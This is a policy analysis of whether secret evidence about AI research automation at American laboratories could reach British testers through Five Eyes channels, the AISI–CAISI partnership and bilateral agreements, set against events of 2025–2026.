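The closest real case went through the cyber link. Researchers at two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to publish and when (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had made the discoveries "in recent months" but didn't say when they reported them, so the public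 doesn't know how long the US government knew before it told the UK.

Some unrelated research confused matters. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded on 1 December that the papers did not threaten those standards, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that the centre told organisations to keep to its existing timetable for adopting them. The papers were public, so any cryptographer could check the NCSC's opinion of them.

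The American government revealed the existence of the secret finding on 2 December. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that outsiders could not tell at that point whether the agencies meant the lattice papers or something else.

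Britain followed within hours, on 2 December, with an NCSC statement in the name of its chief executive, Richard Horne. The statement cited the American advisory and called for urgent action in line with the NCSC's own timetable, but did not change the dates in it.

On 3 December Whitehouse went further than the Americans had, telling journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes his central claim, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security".

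He would not name the algorithms or tell reporters whether the threat involved quantum computers. Questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Under originator control, a senior British official on the receiving end could vouch for the finding in public but could not explain it. Two days later, the companies themselves answered the question of who had made the discovery. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have no plans to publish their methods.

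#### Did Britain check the finding?

Whitehouse's two adjectives mean different things, and he did not explain how the NCSC had arrived at either. "Valid" means that the attack works, at least in theory. GCHQ has the mathematicians to judge that, since its staff worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did. If the NSA sent the mathematics, they could have followed the proof. If it didn't, they could have set a challenge, such as asking the Americans to find the private key for a public key that GCHQ had made. The NSA may also have sent a summary that the NCSC simply believed.

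Whether the discovery was "new" is harder to establish. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing whether a secret agency found it 20 years ago. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, posted on 4 December, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them, and concluded that only people with access to classified information could answer. Whitehouse may have meant that the discovery was new to GCHQ, which GCHQ could check in its own files. If he meant that it was also new to the NSA, he was relying on the NSA's word.

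The timing does little to show whether GCHQ had time for a proper check. The NCSC published its statement on the same day as the NSA's, which suggests that it had some notice, but a press office can write a few paragraphs in an afternoon. GCHQ would have had enough time if the classified message came weeks earlier, but nobody has disclosed when it reached Britain. Whitehouse spoke only for Britain, so it is also unclear from his account whether Canada, Australia and New Zealand received the same message.

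GCHQ probably did at least some checking, though this is a guess based on professional habits. A technical chief with able mathematicians on hand would be taking a needless risk by calling an attack valid on hearsay.

#### How well the secret held

The secret began to leak almost at once, partly through the official advice. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies rely on, without suggesting that anybody had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods it singled out that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, wrote that a reliable source had told him much the same about one such curve, P-256. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company,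 wrote that the company had been briefed. He also advised people to assume that RSA, the other main method, was affected. Soghoian collected these remarks and treated them all as unconfirmed.

They do not quite agree. The NSA's guidance suggested that a larger version of RSA could serve as a stopgap, which would be odd advice if RSA had been completely broken. Still, outsiders had narrowed the possibilities considerably within two days. Anyone giving advice has to specify what people should change, and readers can use that to infer what prompted it. For example, an ally that received secret evidence about a laboratory and then suddenly demanded access to that laboratory's unreleased models would reveal some of what it had learned.

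#### How far the case carries over

The disclosure shows that secret evidence about what unreleased American models can do has reached an ally's government through a Five Eyes channel, and that the ally was willing to endorse it publicly. The evidence came from private companies, so company secrecy did not prevent sharing either. It is unknown how much of the companies' own material was included. Their joint statement describes reporting to the US government and does not mention Britain.

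Several things made this case easier than a report on AI research automation would be. The two governments had the same interest, because a weakness in common encryption exposes both, and telling Britain did not obviously put the companies at a commercial disadvantage. The NSA and GCHQ have been breaking codes together since the Second World War, so the message passed between specialists. And a cryptographic attack either works or it doesn't, whereas a claim that AI accounts for most of a laboratory's speedup is a judgement about causes.

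Suppose the NSA had instead told the NCSC that research at one of these companies had doubled in speed since the spring, mostly because of AI. GCHQ would have had no proof to follow and no challenge to set. Whitehouse could have confirmed that his American partner believed the claim, but to call it valid he would have needed the company's logs, someone who knew how to read them, and a view about what the company's researchers would have achieved without the agents.

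After Britain accepted the evidence, the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the deadline was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what the weakness is, brought their own migration forward from several years out to the first half of 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, since two software companies can move faster than a country's hospitals and power stations, and the American government's own deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031. Whitehouse also noted that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Still, Britain's response suggests that even a warning an ally fully believes may change the tone of its policy well before it changes any dates. That delay would matter more if AI research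 were speeding up over months.

### What the five governments have said together

The members have also made joint public statements about AI. In principle, these could show that the members already share a view of AI research automation and so would be ready for evidence about it.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the six cyber agencies issued a three-page warning addressed mainly to business leaders. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Most of the rest is practical advice, which they admitted was not new. They advised companies to cut unnecessary internet connections, install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, control access, and rehearse for incidents.

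The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) does not mention AI research automation. Its closest remark is that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months because frontier AI is developing so quickly. The agencies do not explain why development is so quick or whether AI is contributing to it, and they give no evidence for the forecast of months. They may all have seen the same classified evidence, or one agency may have supplied the judgement and the others signed. Officials told the news site Axios that the urgency was partly due to the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, those models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. If so, the agencies were reacting partly to products that anybody could try.

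The warning is therefore decent evidence that five governments can agree on wording about a fast-moving AI risk and publish it under six signatures, but weak evidence that they pool what they know about the laboratories.

Two months later, on 25 and 26 August, the home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same countries met in Sydney for the Five Country Ministerial, which deals mostly with borders, terrorism and organised crime. The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), a summary page published on 28 August, lists artificial intelligence and national security as the last of five priorities.

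The Five Country Ministerial (2026) communiqué has a short passage on AI. The ministers committed to working more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for innovation and cyber security. They shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, and "discussed" which characteristics of an AI model might require extra government scrutiny. The communiqué uses "agreed" for a range of actions against terrorism, including joint assessment of emerging threats, so the weaker verb for AI was probably deliberate. The ministers published no list of characteristics or threshold, and they did not mention AI research automation.

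An agreed list would have been useful. For example, the five governments could have agreed that a model deserves scrutiny once it does half of its developer's experimental work without supervision. An American official with evidence that a model had passed that point would then know that the four allies wanted to hear about it, and the allies would know what question the evidence was meant to answer. Without such a list, the official has to decide alone whether the evidence is important enough to send, and then explain to the recipients why it is.

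The ministers may have been the wrong people to write one, because they run police, border and domestic security departments. The British and American bodies that test AI models report to other ministers.

### When members withhold intelligence

A channel that worked in December 2026 could still close when the subject is more awkward. Five Eyes members have withheld intelligence from one another before, usually on a single subject while the rest of their sharing continued.

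In August 2025 CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the American Director of National Intelligence, had signed a directive on 20 July ordering agencies to mark analysis and information on the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations NOFORN, which barred sharing it with any foreign government, including the Five Eyes partners. The order reportedly exempted information that was already public, and did not appear to affect military intelligence that the United States was giving Ukraine for its defence. Britain was deeply involved in supporting Ukraine and had strong reason to follow the talks, but a single official was able to exclude it. The press did not learn of the directive for about a month.

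Allies can also withhold intelligence from the United States. CNN reported on 11 November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. For years, Britain had helped the Americans find such boats so that the coast guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September the American military began destroying the boats instead, killing the people on board. According to CNN's unnamed sources, British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, and the pause had already lasted more than a month. The American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the story false, and the British government kept to its practice of not commenting on intelligence.

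Earlier cutbacks in sharing had other causes. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, British police stopped passing information about the investigation to American colleagues because details kept appearing in American newspapers. They resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. When New Zealand refused to admit an American warship in 1985 because it might be carrying nuclear weapons, the United States cut back the intelligence it supplied, and some restrictions lasted more than 20 years. Yet the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager, in *Secret Power* (1996), found that the two countries' signals-intelligence agencies had kept working together much as before.

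Sharing evidence of AI research automation could raise any of these problems. The Manchester leaks concerned a police inquiry, but a leak that one company's research had doubled in speed could move share prices and alert rivals. The boat strikes are perhaps the most instructive case, because Britain reportedly objected to what its partner would do with the intelligence. An American official might likewise be reluctant to share evidence with a British government considering new AI legislation, because it could be used to justify restricting an American company. Britain could hesitate to share AISI's results if it expected Washington to use them mainly to speed up American laboratories.

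The July 2025 directive is the more worrying precedent for an ally because it is easy to copy. A similar order could make everything about AI research automation NOFORN, perhaps during negotiations with China over limits on AI. American cyber agencies could keep warning Britain about particular weaknesses, so the relationship would look healthy from London. The 1946 agreement creates the duty to notify a partner about withheld material, but it doesn't cover finished assessments or evidence from American companies.

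The United States can also block allies' access to the models themselves. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including users in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About ten days later, two American agencies joined those allies in warning that frontier AI was about to transform cyber attacks. The two models were still unavailable, so the allies could not use them to check this for themselves.

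## Can the partnership between the British and American AI institutes carry the evidence?

AISI and CAISI have their own link outside the Five Eyes. It dates from a memorandum of understanding that the British and American governments signed on 1 April 2024, when both bodies were still called the AI Safety Institute. The link connects people whose job is to test frontier models, so a report on AI research automation would at least reach somebody able to judge it.

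### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the American Commerce Secretary, signed the memorandum. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop a shared approach to testing models, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and collaborate on technical research. They would also explore staff exchanges and share information "across the breadth of their activities". The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, was warmer, promising that the two countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

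None of this wording creates a legal duty. The institutes say only that they "intend to" carry out their joint work, and the British summary has no deadlines, no dispute procedure and no mention of classified information. The much stricter 1946 signals-intelligence agreement required each side to notify the other when it withheld a technique, whereas CAISI could withhold a test result without AISI ever learning that it existed.

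Information sharing also has to be "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The contracts may matter most for evidence of AI research automation, because each institute gets its models and much of its inside information under agreements with the companies. If a company's agreement with CAISI forbids passing on the company's agent records, the memorandum does not entitle AISI to them.

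Both governments that signed the memorandum have left office. A new government can ignore its predecessor's statement of intentions with few consequences, so the institutes' later conduct is a better guide than the memorandum to what the partnership can be used to share.

### The joint tests of late 2024

At first the institutes did more than they had promised. The memorandum mentioned a joint test of a publicly accessible model, but in late 2024 they jointly tested two models before release. These were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes published their findings on each model within four weeks of its launch.

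In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that they ran their tests independently but worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. Both sets of tests included a section on software and AI development, an early and modest attempt to measure whether a model could do AI research.

The American institute used a public set of challenges in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model's quality or speed. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the largest improvement people had achieved. The British institute used its own private tasks. The table combines the results from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI.

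| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A British official who received a secret message saying "the new model scored 48%" would need to know a good deal about the test to interpret the number, as the institutes' own results show. In December, the institutes listed the upgraded Sonnet among the models they compared with o1. Sonnet had scored 57% on the American test in November, yet the best comparison model in December scored only 49%. On the British reasoning tasks, none of the four models on the December comparison list had scored above 47% in November, but the best of them now scored 58%. Perhaps not every model took every test, or perhaps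 the institutes had changed the tasks or the software that turned the models into agents.

Another discrepancy is harder to explain. According to NIST's web summary, o1 solved 36% of the British institute's "apprentice" level hacking tasks, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. The technical report gives 46% for both. One figure may be a mistake, or the two documents may use different scoring rules. Because both documents are public, any reader can spot the mismatch and ask about it, but an ally with only a tearline could not.

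Still, the joint tests are the partnership's best work so far, because each institute had direct access to the model and neither had to take the other's word. AISI published no biology findings from either exercise, which shows that an institute could keep sensitive results out of public view and still take part. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of o1's attempts at hacking tasks, so the American institute was already working with the intelligence community.

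The tests did not show how much of their own research the two companies had handed to their models, and neither institute reported asking. Time was also short, and the early version of o1 had trouble using its tools, which may have lowered its scores. A few weeks of access would be even less adequate for testing AI research ability in 2026, when models are far stronger and companies use them internally for months first.

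### New names and new missions

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute, put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work, and added a criminal misuse team in partnership with the Home Office (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Later that month a minister told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from" and that its research "will be shared with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

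The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. On its government web page, AISI gives its mission as equipping "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The move could help with secret evidence because Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which would receive a finished American assessment through the Five Eyes, is also in the Cabinet Office. Its analysts may now find it easier to consult AISI, but they would still need American consent to show AISI anything under originator control.

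The American institute changed more. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced in June 2025 that it would become CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. AI research automation is not among the examples. CAISI could cover it under another of its tasks, assessing the state of international AI competition, but would then study it mainly to see who is ahead.

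Lutnick's statement also directed CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty could conflict with warning an ally. If CAISI told AISI that an American company had automated most of its research, British ministers might use the warning to argue for a law on frontier AI. CAISI would then have helped to bring about the kind of regulation it is supposed to guard against. A cautious official who foresaw this could decide to send nothing.

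By May 2026 some of CAISI's work was classified. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from across the American government can take part, and developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

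Classified testing should give the American government better evidence, because testers can use secret tasks and companies may be willing to provide more sensitive models. It also makes the evidence harder to share. CAISI cannot send a classified result to AISI under the memorandum alone, because an official with authority over foreign disclosure has to approve the transfer first. NIST's announcement does not mention Britain or any other ally.

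### Who decided what AISI could test in 2026

#### June: the Commerce Department

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on early government access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, stressed that the US government gets this access before any other trusted partner, and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. An ally may therefore be unable to tell whether a given model is covered.

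Ten days later Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Read literally, the order covered AISI's British testers and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then shut off the models for everyone. On 26 June the company said it could again offer Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on general sale the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

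In this case the American government used legal force, and Anthropic had little say. The order came from the head of the department that contains CAISI, so AISI's partnership with CAISI did not protect it. Chatham House argued that shutting out allied institutes does not make the United States better prepared for a crisis and weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in one. That seems right for a crisis that crosses borders, though an official worried about a dangerous flaw in a model could reasonably answer that the first few days should be spent containing it.

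#### July: the institutes ask for notice

Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, told the regulatory news service MLex that delegates from national institutes had called for earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington repeated anything like its Mythos restrictions. The delegates were meeting in Seoul (Yoo, 13 July 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Kim also feared that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

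The delegates were asking only to hear what the American government knew before it acted, which it probably had not been telling them. A promise of notice would also be useful for AI research automation, because a sudden restriction on a model may be the first outward sign that officials have learned something alarming about it. Without an explanation, an institute has to guess whether the cause was a security flaw, a jump in research ability or a commercial dispute.

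*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that later that month the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so allies had no public text from which to work out how it would affect them.

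#### September: Anthropic, then the White House

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, AISI. The Financial Times reported that it was the first major model to launch without AISI being able to test it, and that comparable American organisations did have access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to stay aligned with the administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a related fear that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

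At that point the refusal looked like one company's decision rather than a policy. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and Anthropic did not explain why it had refused. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before.

On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Asked to explain it, a senior administration official said "Because they're American companies"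 and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The official's remark casts some doubt on whether Anthropic acted alone on 1 September. If the policy applied to every new model, it applied to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also said in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that the government already had a say. But nobody has published the request or its date, so Anthropic may have held back before anyone asked.

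The White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared their models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because an American agency can use the extra weeks to repair its own networks. It is a weaker reason to keep AISI from learning that a model can do AI research, since withholding that information doesn't make American networks safer.

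The request was only to delay AISI's tests, but a delay can easily prevent AISI from testing a model before release. Suppose a company allows 30 days between giving the American government a finished model and putting it on sale. If American testers use all 30, AISI gets the model on launch day. If they finish in 20, AISI has 10 days for work that the two institutes found rushed in 2024, when the models were much simpler to test.

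No law required either company to agree to the request, but both knew that three months earlier the Commerce Department had taken two models off the market by sending a letter. In June, RUSI had observed of the voluntary preview that the government can also order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

#### October: the White House again

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

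*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the request may have been in force for longer. The gap with Anthropic lasted at least 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. By the end of November AISI had test results on OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the reversal had some effect. This does not prove that AISI had the model before its launch.

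The reversal was good news for AISI, but it came from the president's office, and the president could withdraw it. Britain had presumably lobbied for the reversal. CAISI is supposed to be AISI's partner, but it does not appear in the public accounts of either decision, so it may have had no part in deciding whether AISI could do its work.

### Which evidence could the institutes share?

The American government could refuse AISI access to a model and still tell it what American testers had found. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025), of King's College London, proposed a way to decide what kinds of information institutes should share.

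The scheme sorts information that would be useful to share by whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it by default. If the answers are unclear, it falls in a "Gray Area", and the institutes decide case by case. If the answer is clearly yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep out of the wider network for now but might still share with particular trusted allies.

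Thurnherr's scheme has no category for AI research automation, but most of the evidence resembles something the scheme does cover. The table applies the scheme to this evidence.

| Evidence | Company secrets? | Harm from a leak? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed way to count the research that agents do | No | Very little | No Brainer |
| A forecast of when a company will automate its research, from published figures | No | Unclear | Gray Area |
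| Detailed tasks for testing research ability | Unclear | Unclear | Gray Area |
| Test results on a released model | Unclear | Unclear | Gray Area |
| Test results on an unreleased model | Yes | Yes | High Trust |
| Agent records and training methods | Yes | Yes | High Trust |

The easiest evidence for CAISI and AISI to share is a common way of counting the work that AI agents do. It would not be alarming in itself, but it would be valuable later. If the institutes had already agreed what counts as a research task that an agent completes unaided, one could report that "agents now complete 60%" and the other would know exactly what the figure meant. They could agree on that definition tomorrow, without a clearance or a company's permission.

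The scheme works less well for test results. Thurnherr puts results in the High Trust tier if the institutes share them before a model's release, and in the Gray Area if they share them afterwards. That is a sensible compromise for many risks, because the public cannot misuse a model it does not have. But a company benefits from AI research automation by using the model inside its own laboratory, so results about it matter most before release. If the company never releases the model, the results stay in the High Trust tier.

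Thurnherr's worry about leaks also applies here. Leaked test results can point competitors towards research directions they would not have thought promising. A rival laboratory that learned which research tasks an unreleased model could do would know which parts of its own work to automate first. Companies may also stop confiding in an institute that shares too freely. That would hurt AISI more than it would a regulator, because AISI cannot compel them to share information.

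The scheme mostly leaves out classification. A forecast that American analysts build from published figures falls in the Gray Area, but officials might still be able to classify it as a compilation, and the institutes' own preferences about sharing would then matter little. Thurnherr was also writing about what both institutes should share with a wider network, assuming that both were well informed and close to frontier companies. Thurnherr warned that this advantage might not last, and Britain began to lose it in September 2026.

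Sharing with trusted allies is therefore the part of the scheme that matters here, but it is also the least detailed. Thurnherr leaves open which allies qualify, who decides, and what the allies should promise in return. The official summary of the 2024 memorandum does not address these questions, though the memorandum would be an obvious place to answer them.

### Is AISI the right receiver?

The case for AISI rests on its staff's expertise. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, The Next Web reported. If so, the US government would benefit from a British second opinion on evidence that even METR's staff found hard to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is also well placed to act as an honest broker on highly technical questions because it belongs to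 neither AI superpower.

The two institutes also have the practical advantage of shared tools. AISI wrote Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models that evaluators in several countries use, and the American institute built its agents for the 2024 hacking tests on it. If CAISI ran a test of research ability in Inspect and sent over the tasks and settings, AISI's staff could read them without converting them and, if they had access to the model, repeat the test. No other link between the two governments is likely to have this much in common at the working level.

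Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, takes the opposite view of AISI's prospects. In comments quoted by The Next Web, McBride called the Mythos episode "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The argument is that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British institute that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne went further and suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. That is not American policy, but it shows how easily access could become a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute.

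Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues instead that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. British legislation would help with some models. Parliament could require a test before a company sold a model in Britain, and it has clear authority over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But a British law would have little power over a model that OpenAI used only for its own research in San Francisco, which is the kind an ally most needs to know about. The United States could also forbid the export of a model that Britain had demanded, leaving the company unable to obey both governments.

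McBride's argument is about who controls the supply of American models, while Brundage's is about who could interpret the evidence, so the two camps are partly discussing different things. The events of 2026 mostly support McBride's argument and do not count against Brundage's. The American government could accept both, keeping control of the models while sending its findings to AISI. That would require an official in Washington who wanted Britain to know, a company willing to let its data be shared there, and a classified channel to AISI, which the memorandum does not provide.

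The partnership would also need AISI to stay good at the work, which depends on access to the strongest models. Its testers can judge a surprising result because they have spent time with those models and know what an ordinary result looks like. If they could test only models already on general sale, they would slowly lose that knowledge and find it harder to judge a secret American report about a much stronger model.

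## What do bilateral technology and defence agreements add?

AISI has staff who could judge American evidence, but it has no channel of its own for receiving classified evidence. Britain's other agreements with its allies might provide one. The main candidates are the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025, the UK–Canada AI security partnership of 2026, AUKUS (the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States) and the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958.

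| Agreement | Binding? | Classified material? | Company data? | AI capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, in one clause |
| UK–Canada partnership | No obligations announced | Yes, through Five Eyes channels | Not mentioned | Yes |
| AUKUS second pillar and export exemptions | The exemptions are law, but nobody has to use them | Yes, if the sender meets the security rules | A company may send some, but need not | Military AI |
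| Mutual Defence Agreement | Yes | Yes | Some, on nuclear subjects | No |

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Most of the AI passage is about scientific research, data centres and exports. In one clause, the governments promise to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI by working on measurement and standards, exchanging staff and "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities".

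That phrase easily covers a model's ability to do AI research, so a CAISI official raising the subject with AISI could cite it as proof that both governments approved. A separate clause on research security promises closer collaboration in "threat analysis including in key technology areas". It might support a warning that a rival state had stolen a laboratory's files, the kind of warning Britain missed in the worked example of Company X.

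But the clauses only endorse such conversations. The September 2025 memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, commits no money and leaves existing agreements unchanged, so officials still need the same permissions as before to share classified test results.

The deal has also barely started. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025. British officials said this followed American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after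 US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

In February 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the governments were discussing "resuming work" (Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). In May an MP asked what had happened to the ministerial working group promised in the memorandum. The British government's reply on 5 June mentioned continuing discussions between ministers but no working group (UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that by late October the deal was tentatively back under negotiation but only partly revived. The governments still disagreed about British online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search, social media and marketplace companies earn from British users.

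The suspension did not cancel the institutes' 2024 memorandum, which is a separate document. But if evidence sharing had depended on the Prosperity Deal, a dispute over farm products and taxes could have stopped it.

### Britain's partnerships with Canada and Norway

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership they first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises "regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities" and better information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The governments commit only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

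The reference to the Five Eyes improves on the British and American institutes' memorandum. Testers in the two countries can discuss methods directly and send anything sensitive over Five Eyes links, which already have secure networks and agreed rules. An intelligence agency at each end would still have to pass any sensitive report to the testers, and the announcement does not specify which channel is "appropriate".

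Britain has information it could share with allies. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain could also be the originating state for evidence about Google DeepMind in London. But in both cases AISI's agreements with the companies might limit what it could pass on, and the announcement does not address company data.

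Britain may not forward American evidence without American consent. In the worked example, the government test result was releasable only to Britain, so AISI could not have discussed it with Canadian testers, even over a secure link. The partnership would help more if Washington sent both countries the same report. They could then compare interpretations and send back joint questions, which American officials might find harder to ignore.

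Britain signed a similar statement with Norway on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises to exchange knowledge about "the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems" and expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway is outside the Five Eyes, and the statement sets up no other channel for sharing sensitive reports. Britain can use agreements like these to share what it already knows, but not to get more evidence from the United States.

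### AUKUS and the arms-export exemptions

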